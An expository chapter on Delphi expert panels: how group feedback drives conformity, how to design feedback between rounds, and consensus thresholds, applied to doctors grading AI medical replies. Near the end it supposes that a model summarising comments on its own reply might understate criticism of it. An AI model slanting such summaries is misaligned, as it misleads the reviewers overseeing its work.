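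Bolger and Wright also suggest that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than serve as a valid guide to expertise. If so, a facilitator who tells the panel that a member is "90% sure" may bring back some of the deference that anonymity was meant to remove.

An early RAND experiment helps to distinguish learning from yielding to the group. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had people answer 20 general-knowledge questions and revise their answers after feedback. Telling them their own percentile in the group, as well as the median and quartiles, gave them no more information about the question itself and did not improve accuracy. Adding a relevant fact did, and people also changed more of their answers.

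Asking panellists why they changed their scores is less reliable, because few will write that they didn't want to be the odd one out, even if it is true, and some won't realise that it is. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) collected 2,298 reasons from three surveys used to choose outcomes for medical research. The most common reason was "time to reflect", with 482 responses. "Vicarious thinking", or considering the matter from someone else's position, was second with 424, and 291 of those mentioned seeing other participants' scores.

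### Moving towards invented answers

Researchers can isolate the effect of a group answer by showing people an invented one. If people move towards it, rereading the question can't be the reason, because nothing in the question supports the invented answer.

In *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) asked 21 participants in a university class to rate nine goals for an imaginary transport project on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the researchers secretly altered the results for the goal of keeping building and running costs low, making it look much less important than the participants had rated it. They chose this goal because the group had seemed to agree on it and would be surprised by the false distribution. They gave no written comments with the false results.

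In the second round, several participants lowered their ratings towards the false average. The researchers then showed participants the real second-round ratings, and by the third round most of the shift had disappeared. Scheibe and colleagues think participants felt free to return to their original view because the group appeared to be moving back towards it. Ratings stayed slightly lower than at the start through the fourth and final round.

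This was one goal in one small class, and how much cost should matter is a question of values, so the result doesn't show that the participants became less accurate. If the class had stopped after two rounds, the researchers would have recorded a view that many members gave up as soon as the numbers changed.

Scheibe and colleagues also compared how participants changed their ratings with their answers to a questionnaire afterwards. Participants who ended closest to the most common rating tended to be less satisfied with the process. The researchers warned that anonymity may encourage people to capitulate "only on paper" while keeping their real opinion. They also noted that the rounds went so fast that participants wrote few comments, so most of the feedback was charts of the ratings.

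In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, a master's thesis at Iowa State University, Tolon (2005) asked panellists to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, a task with correct answers and one for which they had more than enough mathematics. They then received false figures presented as the group's response. Most moved towards the false figures, and further rounds strengthened the effect. Their confidence mostly rose as well. A facilitator who looked only at agreement and confidence would have thought the panel was doing well.

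Someone judging an irregular shape has little evidence to rely on when the group seems to disagree. A doctor who has seen a poor kidney result has a definite fact to weigh against the majority view and may be harder to sway. Honest facilitators also don't invent feedback, but even an accurate summary can mislead panellists when most of the panel is wrong.

Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, studied that situation with 52 students. The students answered five questions ten times each, and between attempts they saw how other participants had answered, without names or reasons. A right answer earned 10 tokens, "I am not sure" earned 6 and a wrong answer earned nothing, so guessing earned more on average than "I am not sure" only for students who were more than 60% sure of their answer.

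The students influenced one another substantially, even on logic puzzles that each could have solved alone. Students who began with the right answer were right about 90% of the time afterwards. About half of those who began unsure were right by the tenth attempt, compared with about a quarter of those who began with a wrong answer. The group did worst on questions that Girard and colleagues call tricky, where one wrong answer looks obviously right.

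The gabapentin question could be tricky in this sense, because 300 mg three times a day is a familiar dose and a doctor who overlooks the kidney result has no reason to hesitate. A difficult question about a rare disease may be safer, because doctors who realise they don't know the answer can choose "cannot judge" and wait for someone to give a reason.

### 628 experts and the 75% line

The best evidence from working experts comes from five Delphi studies on schizophrenia. Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, asked mental health professionals around the world which aspects of a patient's functioning, such as attention, matter in assessing or treating the disorder. Each study covered one profession: psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists or social workers. Of the 777 people who answered the first round, 628 completed all three.

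In the first round, the experts answered open questions, and the researchers drew up lists of 160 to 184 categories from the answers. In the second round, the experts marked each category as relevant or not. In the third, they marked each category again after they saw their own previous answer and the percentage of the panel that had marked the category as relevant.

The experts kept most of their ratings, changing 12,038 of 107,585 (11.2%). Half of them changed fewer than 8% of their own, but one changed 82%.

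When the feedback showed that at least 75% of panellists had called a category relevant, support for it usually rose further. When the percentage was lower, support usually fell. The odds of support rising, by any amount, were 15.3 times as high at or above 75% as below it (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 23.0). For example, if a category below that level had a 25% chance of gaining support, one at or above it would have an 84% chance. Barrios and colleagues recommend 75% as a consensus threshold because of this pattern, but the majority view isn't necessarily correct at the level where support starts to grow.

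They also report how the average expert's ratings divided between keeping and changing an answer.

| What the expert did in round three | Feedback of 75% or more | Feedback below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Kept an answer that matched the group's | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Left the group's answer | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Switched to the group's answer | 5.5% | 13.7% |
| Kept an answer that differed from the group's | 6.4% | 39.9% |

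Above the line, 11.9% of ratings (5.5 plus 6.4) began outside the group's answer, and experts switched about 46% of these (5.5 out of 11.9) to match the group. Below the line, they switched about 26% (13.7 out of 53.6). Both rates are approximate because they come from percentages averaged over people who differed in how many ratings fell in each row.

The second column puts 53.6% of raters outside the majority, but on a yes-or-no question no more than half can be. Barrios and colleagues seem to have treated "not relevant" as the group's answer whenever support fell short of 75%. If so, the 26% are experts who withdrew their support from a category that had less than 75%. Where 60% had called a category relevant, those experts left the majority. The columns therefore may not show that a large majority attracts outsiders almost twice as strongly as a small one.

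They use "agreement" to mean the share of experts who called a category relevant, so a category that 80% of them rejected has 20% agreement. If support then drops to 10%, the experts agree with each other more than before, although the reported agreement has fallen. The statement that consensus weakens below 75% therefore holds only for categories that at least half the experts had supported.

Barrios and colleagues conclude that profession, experience, age, sex and region had no significant effect on who changed. Their regressions are less clear, since five of the eight were statistically significant, although none explained more than about 7% of the variation. For categories below the line, social workers were about 16 percentage points more likely than psychiatrists to keep an answer that differed from the group's. The social workers were a separate panel with its own list, so this difference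 may reflect the list as much as the people.

### What a group without feedback would have shown

All 628 experts saw the group's percentages, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers without seeing them. Simple mistakes could account for much of the 46%.

In a hypothetical panel of 1,000 experts, 920 consider a category relevant, 80 don't, and each has a 5% chance of ticking the wrong box. On the first pass, 878 tick "relevant" and 122 tick "not relevant", and 46 of those 122 do so by mistake. All 1,000 then answer again without feedback. Almost all of the 46 now tick the box they meant, and a few of the other 76 tick the wrong box, so about 48 of the 122 (39%) switch to the majority even though nobody has influenced them. Only about 5% of the 878 leave the majority, close to the 4% in Barrios and colleagues' data (3.7 out of 88.1).

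In this example, as many people join the majority as leave it, so its size doesn't change. Among the real experts, 5.5% of ratings joined and 3.7% left, a net gain of 1.8 percentage points. Random slips could explain all of this movement except the net gain, and the feedback may not have caused that gain either. The experts were also reminded of their own earlier answers, which would have helped them correct old slips and avoid new ones. That alone raises agreement on a category that nearly everyone supports.

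Slips don't explain the fall in support below 75%. If 60% of experts really consider a category relevant, correcting slips would slightly raise its support. Barrios and colleagues point to their instructions, which asked for a final list "as short as possible" that still covered patients' main needs. An expert who wanted a shorter list and saw only moderate support for a category had a good reason to drop it. Some experts might have dropped the same categories on a second reading without knowing what anyone else thought.

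The researchers could have settled much of this with a comparison group, by showing a random half of the experts their own earlier answers but no group percentages. Both halves would have had the same instructions, reminder and time to think, so the difference between them would have measured the effect of the percentages. Dalkey's small control group at RAND converged about as much as the feedback group on most questions, which is a reason to expect a smaller difference than the raw changes suggest.

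A panel that grades AI replies can make the same comparison with little extra work by hiding the group's ratings from each panellist on a random selection of items. If ratings converge as much on those items as on the rest, seeing the group's ratings contributed little to the convergence.

### Why feedback can still help

Panels often become more accurate after group feedback. Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups usually did better than groups whose members answered independently. In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), Rowe, Wright and McColl found that feedback in the form of either statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. They also found that people who changed their minds tended to move towards the majority, which would improve accuracy if the majority was usually right.

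A theory published by Parenté and Anderson-Parenté in 1987 explains how yielding to the group could improve its answers. In this theory, people who know little about a question move their answers towards the group's, while those who know more keep theirs, which improves the weak answers without losing the good ones. Several studies, including Rowe and Wright's, have found that people with more expertise change their answers less.

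Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, tested how social influence affects estimates. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to estimate 16 quantities, such as the height of the world's tallest building. Each of three conditions had between 92 and 96 students, who answered every question twice. In one condition they worked alone. In the other two, groups of eight to ten saw one another's estimates and confidence ratings and discussed the question in an online chat for 90 seconds before answering again. Groups in one of these conditions earned money for individual accuracy, and groups in the other earned it for the accuracy of the group's median. This difference in incentives had no consistent effect.

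Students who discussed the questions improved on 12 of the 16, while those who worked alone did not significantly improve on any. For the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet), the typical error fell from 1,723 to 1,148 feet in the groups paid for individual accuracy, and from 1,770 to 1,673 feet among students working alone. The best estimator in each group changed their estimates less than the others did on 12 questions, and the worst changed theirs more on all 16.

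This experiment provides better evidence than Barrios and colleagues did, because the condition without discussion rules out a second look as the main cause. But the students had exchanged reasons as well as numbers, so the experiment can't show the effect of the numbers alone. The worst estimators also moved most partly because someone whose estimate is wildly wrong is usually far from the group's median and has further to move.

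An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) comes closer to testing the effect of numbers alone, because participants saw other people's estimates but exchanged no arguments. The researchers reported that estimates became more alike and people more confident, but accuracy did not improve. Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that accuracy did improve. They measured error as the absolute difference between estimate and truth, whereas Lorenz and colleagues had used the logarithm of their ratio, and they used statistical tests that compare each person's two answers. In Gürçay and colleagues' own study, confidence did not rise consistently after discussion.

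It is harder to predict whether the kidney specialist would hold out. Barrios and colleagues cite three other studies that, like theirs, found no link between panellists' characteristics and how much they changed their opinions. One of these, by Bolger, Stranieri, Wright and Yearwood (2011), is about whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or simply induces consensus. Like Barrios and colleagues, they found that people who changed their opinion tended to move towards the majority. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) propose counting only changes for the better. In their forecasting experiment, the number of other people's opinions someone saw affected how likely that person was to change their own, but not how much the changes improved the forecasts.

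### Ratings can close in while the median stays put

Group feedback can bring the typical panellist closer to the truth without improving the panel's answer. Suppose the answer is the median of nine ratings, and after feedback the panellists move part of the way towards it without crossing it. Four ratings are still at or below the median and four at or above it, so the median doesn't change.

The model that Gürçay and colleagues propose has this property. It treats a person's second estimate as a weighted average of the first estimate and the group's median:

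second estimate = (*c*/*n*) × own first estimate + (1 − *c*/*n*) × group median

Here *n* is the size of the group and *c* is the number of members the person expects to do worse on that question. In a group of ten, someone who expects only two others to do worse moves 80% of the way to the median. The model predicted smaller individual errors on 15 of the 16 questions. But these moves don't change the median of a group with an odd number of members, and in a group with an even number they can shift it only within the gap between the two middle estimates. Gürçay and colleagues conclude that the groups' combined estimates improved too, but their two main tests of accuracy compared the errors of individuals.

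When a panel grades AI, only the combined result counts, and under the RAND/UCLA rules that result can change even if the median doesn't. The earlier panel of three cardiologists and six general physicians disagreed about the heart tablets, so the advice was rated uncertain. Suppose the panel's ratings were 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. If one cardiologist sees the feedback and moves from 3 to 4, without anyone having learned anything new about the tablets, the median is still 7, but only two ratings remain in 1–3, so the advice is now rated appropriate.

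The median changes only if someone's rating crosses it. If two of the general physicians who gave a 7 read a cardiologist's comment about patients who never restarted their tablets and lower their ratings to 5, five of the nine ratings are now below 7 and the median falls to 5. Conformity to the median can't explain this change, because the two physicians were already at the median. To find out whether the panel learned anything, a facilitator can start by checking whether panellists gave reasons for the ratings that crossed the median, though a few of these will be mistakes.

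### What lost independence costs

Combining several opinions helps because people make different mistakes. If nine raters each have a 70% chance of judging a reply correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is correct about 90% of the time. If all nine copy one person's view, the majority is correct 70% of the time, as often as that person alone.

Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. For ratings that the facilitator averages, a standard formula gives the number of independent raters that would do equally well. Suppose each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average of *n* ratings then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For *m* independent raters it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

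*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine doctors rating with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent raters.

| Correlation between errors | Nine raters are worth | Ninety raters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation ρ is positive, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent raters. The correlation can be negative if one rater's mistakes tend to offset another's, and the panel is then equivalent to a larger number of independent raters than it actually has. For nine raters with a correlation of −0.05, the formula gives 15 independent raters. Dalkey made the same point in 1975 and added that nobody had studied how far anonymity or the random selection of experts reduces the dependence between their errors.

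Shared training or a shared draft answer can correlate the raters' errors before the first round. Feedback acts later, after panellists have voted. If nine panellists vote independently and then all switch to the majority's answer, the final answer is the same as the first-round majority's and is still correct about 90% of the time.

When feedback moves panellists toward the majority, the final vote no longer shows how sure the panel should be. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and nine independent panellists who are each right 70% of the time. If they split five to four, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because four votes on each side cancel out and leave one. If they vote nine to nil, they are right more than 99.9% of the time. If feedback turns a five-to-four split into a unanimous vote, a reader who sees only the final round will think the verdict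 is nearly certain when it has a 30% chance of being wrong. The facilitator can prevent this by publishing the first-round votes beside the final ones.

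## Designing the feedback between rounds

After the first round of ratings, the facilitator must decide what to send back to the panellists. Bolger and colleagues point out that the usual advice on the form of feedback comes from practitioners, without laboratory evidence to support it. The main medical trials of feedback took place within surveys that chose which outcomes every study of a treatment should report, or what surgeons should tell patients before an operation. These choices have no correct answer, so the trials could measure whether feedback increased agreement but not whether it improved accuracy. The evidence on accuracy comes from general-knowledge questions and forecasts.

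### Median or full distribution

In the earlier example, three cardiologists and six general physicians rated the advice about heart tablets 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. If the facilitator sends only the median, panellists see a 7 and can't tell that three colleagues thought the advice inappropriate. The mean, 5.9, suggests mild doubt, although nobody gave an uncertain rating. Adding the quartiles, 3 and 8, shows that the ratings vary widely, but panellists need to see all nine ratings to know that they form two groups with nobody in between.

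In *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse*, panellists received medians and interquartile ranges, while those in *Gender and mental health of adolescents* received bar charts that showed their own answers beside everyone else's. With nine panellists, the full distribution for each item fits on one line of digits. This weakens the usual argument for a single number, which is that a separate chart for each of 80 items takes a while to read. The case for showing the distribution is based on reasoning alone, because the medical trials compared other features of the feedback.

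### Numbers or reasons

In the RAND experiment by Dalkey and colleagues, a relevant fact improved accuracy, which supports sending panelists reasons as well as numbers. But the experimenters had chosen the fact, whereas the facilitator of a medical panel usually doesn't know which of nine comments is right.

Rowe and Wright measured accuracy under several kinds of feedback in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). According to a blog summary of Delphi research, *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), which appears to describe the same comparison, people who received reasons changed fewer of their forecasts than people who received statistics or simply answered again, yet their accuracy improved most. This is consistent with the idea that reasons help people learn, while numbers alone mostly encourage them to follow the group.

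Showing panelists each other's reasons doesn't always improve their answers. In a forecasting experiment by Bolger and colleagues, 252 people recruited online answered ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. Each then read 6 to 18 other people's answers with reasons, and two-thirds of those answers always disagreed with their own. Participants changed only about one answer in ten, and the changes for the worse roughly cancelled out those for the better. On one question, far more people switched from the right answer to the wrong one than the other way. Forecasts are a hard test of reasons because events can go against the best argument, whereas a doctor who reads a comment about a kidney result can check it in the case.

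Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared experts in a working panel who received summary statistics and written reasons with others who received only the reasons. Both groups changed their opinions to a similar degree. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, however, agreement developed differently between the groups, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw only reasons.

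More experts dropped out when they also saw the statistics, and if those who left held minority views, their leaving could itself have raised agreement. Meijering and Tobi did not measure accuracy, so agreement may have fallen because the reasons exposed a real dispute, or only because they confused people. In the third round, the experts said they wanted both kinds of feedback and found the reasons somewhat more useful.

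Facilitators sometimes cut comments for fear of overloading the panel. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, tested whether more comments increase the workload, apparently in the same experiment as the forecasting one. Participants gave their workload a median rating of 53 out of 100, about the same as for computer tasks in general, and the rating did not rise significantly with the number of comments. Varied arguments felt harder to read than one argument in different words only in the largest groups, of 19. A panel of nine can therefore probably cope with every comment on an item, although these participants had ten one-line questions rather than 60 long AI replies.

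### One summary or one for each group

Pooled feedback combines everyone's ratings into one summary. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing core outcomes, warns that pooling hides differences between groups and makes the final list depend on how many people from each group took part. The British trial of family doctors and managers compared pooled feedback with feedback from a panellist's own profession. Later trials tested a third option, showing every group's ratings separately.

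Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, ran their trials within three surveys on bowel cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. Patients and health professionals rated items such as possible complications from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). For the second round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings side by side. Everyone also saw their own earlier rating. 675 people gave second-round ratings. A group kept an item if at least 70% of its members rated it from 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it from 1 to 3.

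The feedback format made no difference to how many ratings people changed or how far they moved them, but it did seem to affect which items stayed in. Depending on the survey and the group, between 3% and 22% of items stayed in under one format but not the other. Patients and professionals also agreed more often on which items to keep or drop if they had seen each other's ratings.

| Survey | Agreement after own group's ratings | Agreement after both groups' ratings |
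|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 65% of 46 items | 74% of 46 items |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% of 34 items | 94% of 34 items |
| Oesophageal cancer | 65% of 29 items | 78% of 51 items |

The 22% figure probably overstates the effect of the format. It comes from the bowel cancer patients, 42 of whom saw one format and 44 the other. With groups that small, an item that 70% of all such patients consider essential could easily score 65% in one group and 75% in the other, even if both saw identical feedback. Brookes and colleagues found that for about a third of the items with different outcomes, the two percentages were less than five points apart.

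The gains in agreement also need careful interpretation. The oesophageal percentages cover different sets of items, because people who saw only their own group's ratings also received a shorter questionnaire. In the bowel cancer survey, patients and professionals agreed to keep ten items under either format, so the whole gain came from items they agreed to drop, which rose from 20 to 24. Seeing the other group's ratings may have made people more willing to drop items, which is useful for shortening a list but less useful for deciding whether an AI's reply is dangerous.

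One of the items was passing blood, which bowel cancer patients had given an average of 7 in the first round and professionals a 5. Among patients who then saw both averages, 55% rated it essential, compared with 79% of those who saw only the patients' average. Patients who saw the professionals' average were also less likely to call the number of lymph nodes removed essential (56% against 74%), even though professionals had rated that item higher than patients had. Deference to professionals therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it seems to fit the result for passing blood, a symptom that patients know at first hand.

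In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues tested all three options in a survey on prostate cancer. In the second round, 109 patients and 49 professionals rated 79 outcomes after seeing either their own group's ratings, both groups' ratings separately, or both groups' ratings combined. Patients and professionals agreed on 92% of outcomes with the first format and 90% with the second. With the third, they agreed on 84% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section. MacLennan and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the formats and suggest that there was little room for one because agreement was already 84% to 91% in the first round.

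That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the breast reconstruction survey also began with wide agreement and still showed a gain of 12 points. But that gain amounts to only four items, and each format in the prostate trial had only about 15 professionals, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two results.

For AI grading, the better argument for separate ratings is that they show panellists who objects. If all three cardiologists rate the advice about heart tablets low, the general physicians have a reason to ask what cardiologists see that they don't. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, reviewed the research and concluded that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate in a varied group that protects its minority's views. Separate ratings can remove a panellist's anonymity, though. If the panel has only one kidney specialist,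 anyone who knows who is on the panel can tell whose rating appears in the line "kidney specialists: 2". The facilitator can avoid this by using a broader label, such as "hospital specialists".

### Showing panellists their own first rating

Weeks may pass between rounds, so few panellists will remember their earlier ratings. In *The effects of feeding back experts’ own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018), Meijering and Tobi randomly assigned experts to receive feedback with or without their own first ratings. Experts who didn't see their own ratings changed them more often and seemed to move further towards the group. Agreement rose by a similar amount in both conditions.

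Some of the extra changes may have been accidental. An expert who gave a 6, forgot it and then gave a 7 counts as having changed, although their opinion is the same. Experts who couldn't see their own earlier rating may also have leaned on the group's, which was the only one they were shown. The trial did not measure accuracy, and panellists can also anchor on their own first rating when it was wrong. Still, a panellist who sees their earlier 2 and the reason they gave for it has to decide whether that reason was mistaken. They have much less to reconsider if they see only the rating.

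### Returning every item or only the disputed ones

Sending back only the items without consensus saves time. *Consensus on Integrated Care for Older People Among Dutch Experts* did this and told panellists how far they had agreed on each item. MacLennan and colleagues returned all 79 outcomes and acknowledged that this may have been a burden.

Returning only the disputed items to the panel can raise the number with consensus even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 items are so close to the threshold that small random changes in the ratings give each a 50% chance of passing in any round. In the first round, 50 pass. The facilitator sends back the other 50, and 25 of those pass. The final count is 75, whereas rating all 100 again would have produced about 50. Real ratings vary less from round to round, so the effect will usually be smaller, but it can only raise the count because items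 that have passed are not rated again.

Returning only disputed items can also keep the panel from seeing the most useful comment. The kidney specialist rated the gabapentin reply 2, but seven of the nine panellists rated it 7 or more, so the RAND/UCLA rules classed it as appropriate, with agreement. The reply would not go back to the panel, and the other panellists would never read the specialist's comment about the woman's kidneys.

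A sensible compromise, though no trial supports it, is to return the disputed items to the panel, along with any item where a comment mentions a fact that other panelists seem to have missed and a random sample of the rest. If a fifth of the sampled items lose their consensus in the second round, the facilitator knows that many of the first-round results were unstable.

### What the facilitator can change

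The facilitator reads every comment and decides which ones panellists see. According to MacFarlane and Zierhut, some facilitators share all the comments and others share only those from people who gave unusually high or low ratings. The second policy would leave out the comment of a panellist who gave a typical rating of 7 but wrote "assuming her kidneys are normal". Schifano and Niederberger add that researchers often don't analyse written comments systematically, so readers of a study may not be able to tell why one comment was shared and another wasn't.

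A summary can make a comment seem weaker or stronger without misquoting anyone. "Poor kidney function, this dose will accumulate" might become "some concern about the dose", which leaves out the reason the other panellists would need to check. If five people write that 300 mg is the usual dose and the facilitator lists all five remarks, the same reason looks like five separate ones. In experiments, panellists have shifted their answers towards invented feedback, so a slanted summary could probably influence them too.

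Facilitators can also reword the items, which is sometimes necessary, for instance when panelists point out that a case left out the patient's kidney result. But rewording can also hide a disagreement by making the item vaguer. Suppose a panel is split over the criterion "The reply must recommend a dose reduced for her kidney function". The facilitator changes it to "The reply must recommend an appropriate dose", and everyone rates it 9. Nobody has changed their mind, and a grader can no longer tell from the criterion what to look for.

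A reworded item is a new item, so panellists should rate it without seeing the old ratings. The published study should include both versions. Sending panellists' comments word for word, and having a second person check any selection of them, would further limit the facilitator's influence. These precautions are reasonable, but they too lack empirical support.

### Using AI to revise items and summarise evidence

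In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) compared statements reworded by people with statements reworded largely by an AI. Fifty clinicians, researchers and patient representatives, randomly divided into two panels of 25, rated 28 statements about RNA medicines, a class that includes mRNA vaccines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the panel agreed with it. Human reviewers rewrote the failed statements for one panel. For the other, a language-model system summarised the supporting papers, found relevant passages and drafted new wording, with a log linking each edit to a comment or source. Two researchers checked the drafts.

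With human revision, the number of statements that passed rose from 20 to 26. With AI-assisted revision, it rose from 13 to 24. Nello and colleagues conclude that the AI rescued a greater proportion of failed statements, but the proportions were nearly equal, at 11 of 15 (73%) with AI-assisted revision and 6 of 8 (75%) with human revision.

The two methods did about equally well, but the study can't show that either helped, because no panel re-rated the failed statements in their original wording and some would have passed a second vote by chance. The largest difference arose before any revisions, when two randomly formed panels rated the same 28 statements and one passed 20 while the other passed 13.

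Nello and colleagues also write in the abstract that the AI substantially reduced manual work, but they acknowledge among the study's limitations that nobody recorded the time or the cost. The log of edits is an advantage because an outsider can use it to see which comment led to which change. The AI's drafts needed only four small corrections. In three of them, a reviewer deleted a sentence beginning with "However" as unnecessary. Those deletions may have been harmless, but such sentences often contain an exception, and people agree more easily with a statement without its exceptions.

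*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) proposes a larger role for AI. In this method, developed at Google, a language model answers the same items as a small panel of senior experts and provides a baseline drawn from the published evidence. A facilitator then compares the model's ratings and reasons with the experts'. Speed and Metwally tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

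The first test measured whether Gemini could reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus documents from evidence available when each was written. The results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions (95%), while the discussion reports 84% of 32. Both figures may be too high, because the model's training data could have included the documents, and an instruction to use only earlier sources would not remove what it had learned from them.

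In the second test, Gemini took the same side as the majority of six sleep specialists on 19 of 20 questions about insomnia. The exception was a question about a newer class of sleeping pills. The specialists were cautious, partly because long-term data were limited, but Gemini recommended the pills without qualification. If a model like Gemini summarised the evidence for a panel, panellists might not see such reservations.

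The last test used two panels of six experts on exercise training. Each panel rated its items only once, so these were not Delphi panels in the usual sense and provide no evidence about feedback between rounds. The totals count all 159 of the strength-training panel's topics as some form of consensus, although the text mentions a few that did not reach it. Only 60 had strong consensus, and another 94 had "conditional" consensus, meaning that the ratings varied but the written reasons seemed compatible. A single facilitator decided the conditional cases, so more than half of the reported consensus depended on one person's reading of the comments. Speed and Metwally also credit the AI with helping to resolve differences, but they had no panel without AI for comparison.

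Neither study tested whether the panels' conclusions were correct. An AI could still save a facilitator time by grouping similar comments, provided that panellists can also read the originals. It should not be the model whose reply the panel is grading, since that model might understate criticism of its own answer. Panellists should see the AI's summary only after their first rating, or it becomes another anchor.

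### A feedback sheet for one disputed answer

This is what one of the general physicians might receive about the heart tablets. The reasons and their sources are invented, like the ratings.

| Part | What the panellist reads |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice | Stop both heart tablets until the stomach bug is over. |
| Your first rating and reason | 7: "Protects her kidneys while she is dehydrated." |
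| Cardiologists (3) | 2, 3, 3 |
| General physicians (6) | 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 |
| Strongest reason for a high rating | "These tablets can damage the kidneys of a dehydrated patient." Source: the warnings in the manufacturer's prescribing information. |
| Strongest reason for a low rating | "The reply doesn't tell her when to restart them. I admitted four patients last winter who never did." Source: the panellist's own patients, with no published figures. |
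| Your second rating | 1 to 9, or "cannot judge" |
| Your explanation | What fact changed your mind, or persuaded you not to change it? If there was none, write "none". |

The sheet leaves out the overall median because it would add no information to the nine ratings and would give panellists a single number to move towards. Each reason comes with its source so that panellists can weigh a doctor's memory of four patients differently from an official warning. They can also check that the reply gives no restart date. The facilitator should choose reasons that others can check, and should attach all nine comments word for word in case the selection is poor.

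Everyone has to answer the last question. If only those who changed their rating had to explain why, a busy panellist could avoid the work by changing nothing. If the question were optional, many panellists would skip it. In *“Vicarious thinking” was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) invited participants in three surveys to explain their changed ratings, and 53%, 29% and 65% of those eligible gave at least one reason.

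The reasons are the only part of this sheet supported by experiments that measured accuracy, and those experiments did not involve doctors grading AI. Bolger and colleagues also compared giving one argument on each side with giving three and found no significant effect on accuracy, so one reason for each side may be enough. Trials support showing separate ratings for each specialty and reminding panellists of their own first rating, but only through the effects on agreement or on how much people changed their ratings. The case for naming sources, omitting the median and asking about facts rests on reasoning alone.

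The answers to the last question matter most when a small change in the ratings alters the result. For example, one cardiologist's move from 3 to 4 is enough to change the verdict on the heart tablet advice from uncertain to appropriate. If that cardiologist answered "none", the facilitator can report that the verdict changed although nobody had learned a new fact.

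## Setting the consensus rule and measuring convergence

Whether a panel's final ratings count as consensus depends on the chosen rule, and one or two changed ratings can be enough to satisfy it. In an invented example, nine panellists use the RAND/UCLA scale to rate an AI's advice to the parent of a feverish toddler, and the rule requires at least 75% of ratings to be from 7 to 9. The first-round ratings are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, so five of the nine (56%) are in that range. After feedback, the panellists who gave 5 and 6 change their ratings to 7 and the others keep theirs, which raises the share to seven of nine (78%) and satisfies the rule.

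| Measure | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Share rating 7–9 | 56% | 78% |
| Total distance from the median | 12 | 9 |
| Interquartile range, median counted in both halves | 2 | 0 |
| Interquartile range, median left out | 3 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Standard deviation divided by the mean | 29% | 27% |

The item now has consensus, and the total distance from the median has fallen by a quarter. But the two panellists with the strongest objections, who rated the item 3 and 4, haven't changed their scores. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, barely changes because the mean rises from 6.1 to 6.4, further from those two scores.

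Some studies therefore combine two measures. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, which concerns the treatment of tics in children, requires 75% agreement and also checks the coefficient of variation (the last row of the table). If the coefficient exceeds 25%, the panel discusses the item at a meeting. The fever advice would reach 75% agreement but would still go to a meeting because its coefficient is above 25%.

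### What each measure leaves out

Percentage agreement is the share of ratings in a chosen part of the scale. It's easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect how far the other ratings are from that part. If the panellist who gave a 3 had given a 1, agreement on the fever advice would still be 78%.

Percentage thresholds are also coarse in small panels. With nine panellists, a 70% rule and a 75% rule both require seven people, while an 80% rule requires eight. Small panels also pass more items by luck. If each panellist independently has a 60% chance of rating an item 7 or more, the item will meet the 75% rule 23% of the time with a panel of nine, but less than 5% of the time with a panel of 36.

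The interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles, excludes the extremes. Textbooks and software calculate quartiles in different ways, which can change the result when there are only nine ratings. After feedback, the interquartile range for the fever advice is 0 by one common method and 2 by another. Under a rule that allowed a maximum of 1, the item would pass or fail depending on the software.

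Kendall's W needs several items, because it measures whether the raters put them in the same order. It runs from 0 to 1. If *m* raters rank *n* items, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank total and the average total, then without tied ranks

*W* = 12*S*/(*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

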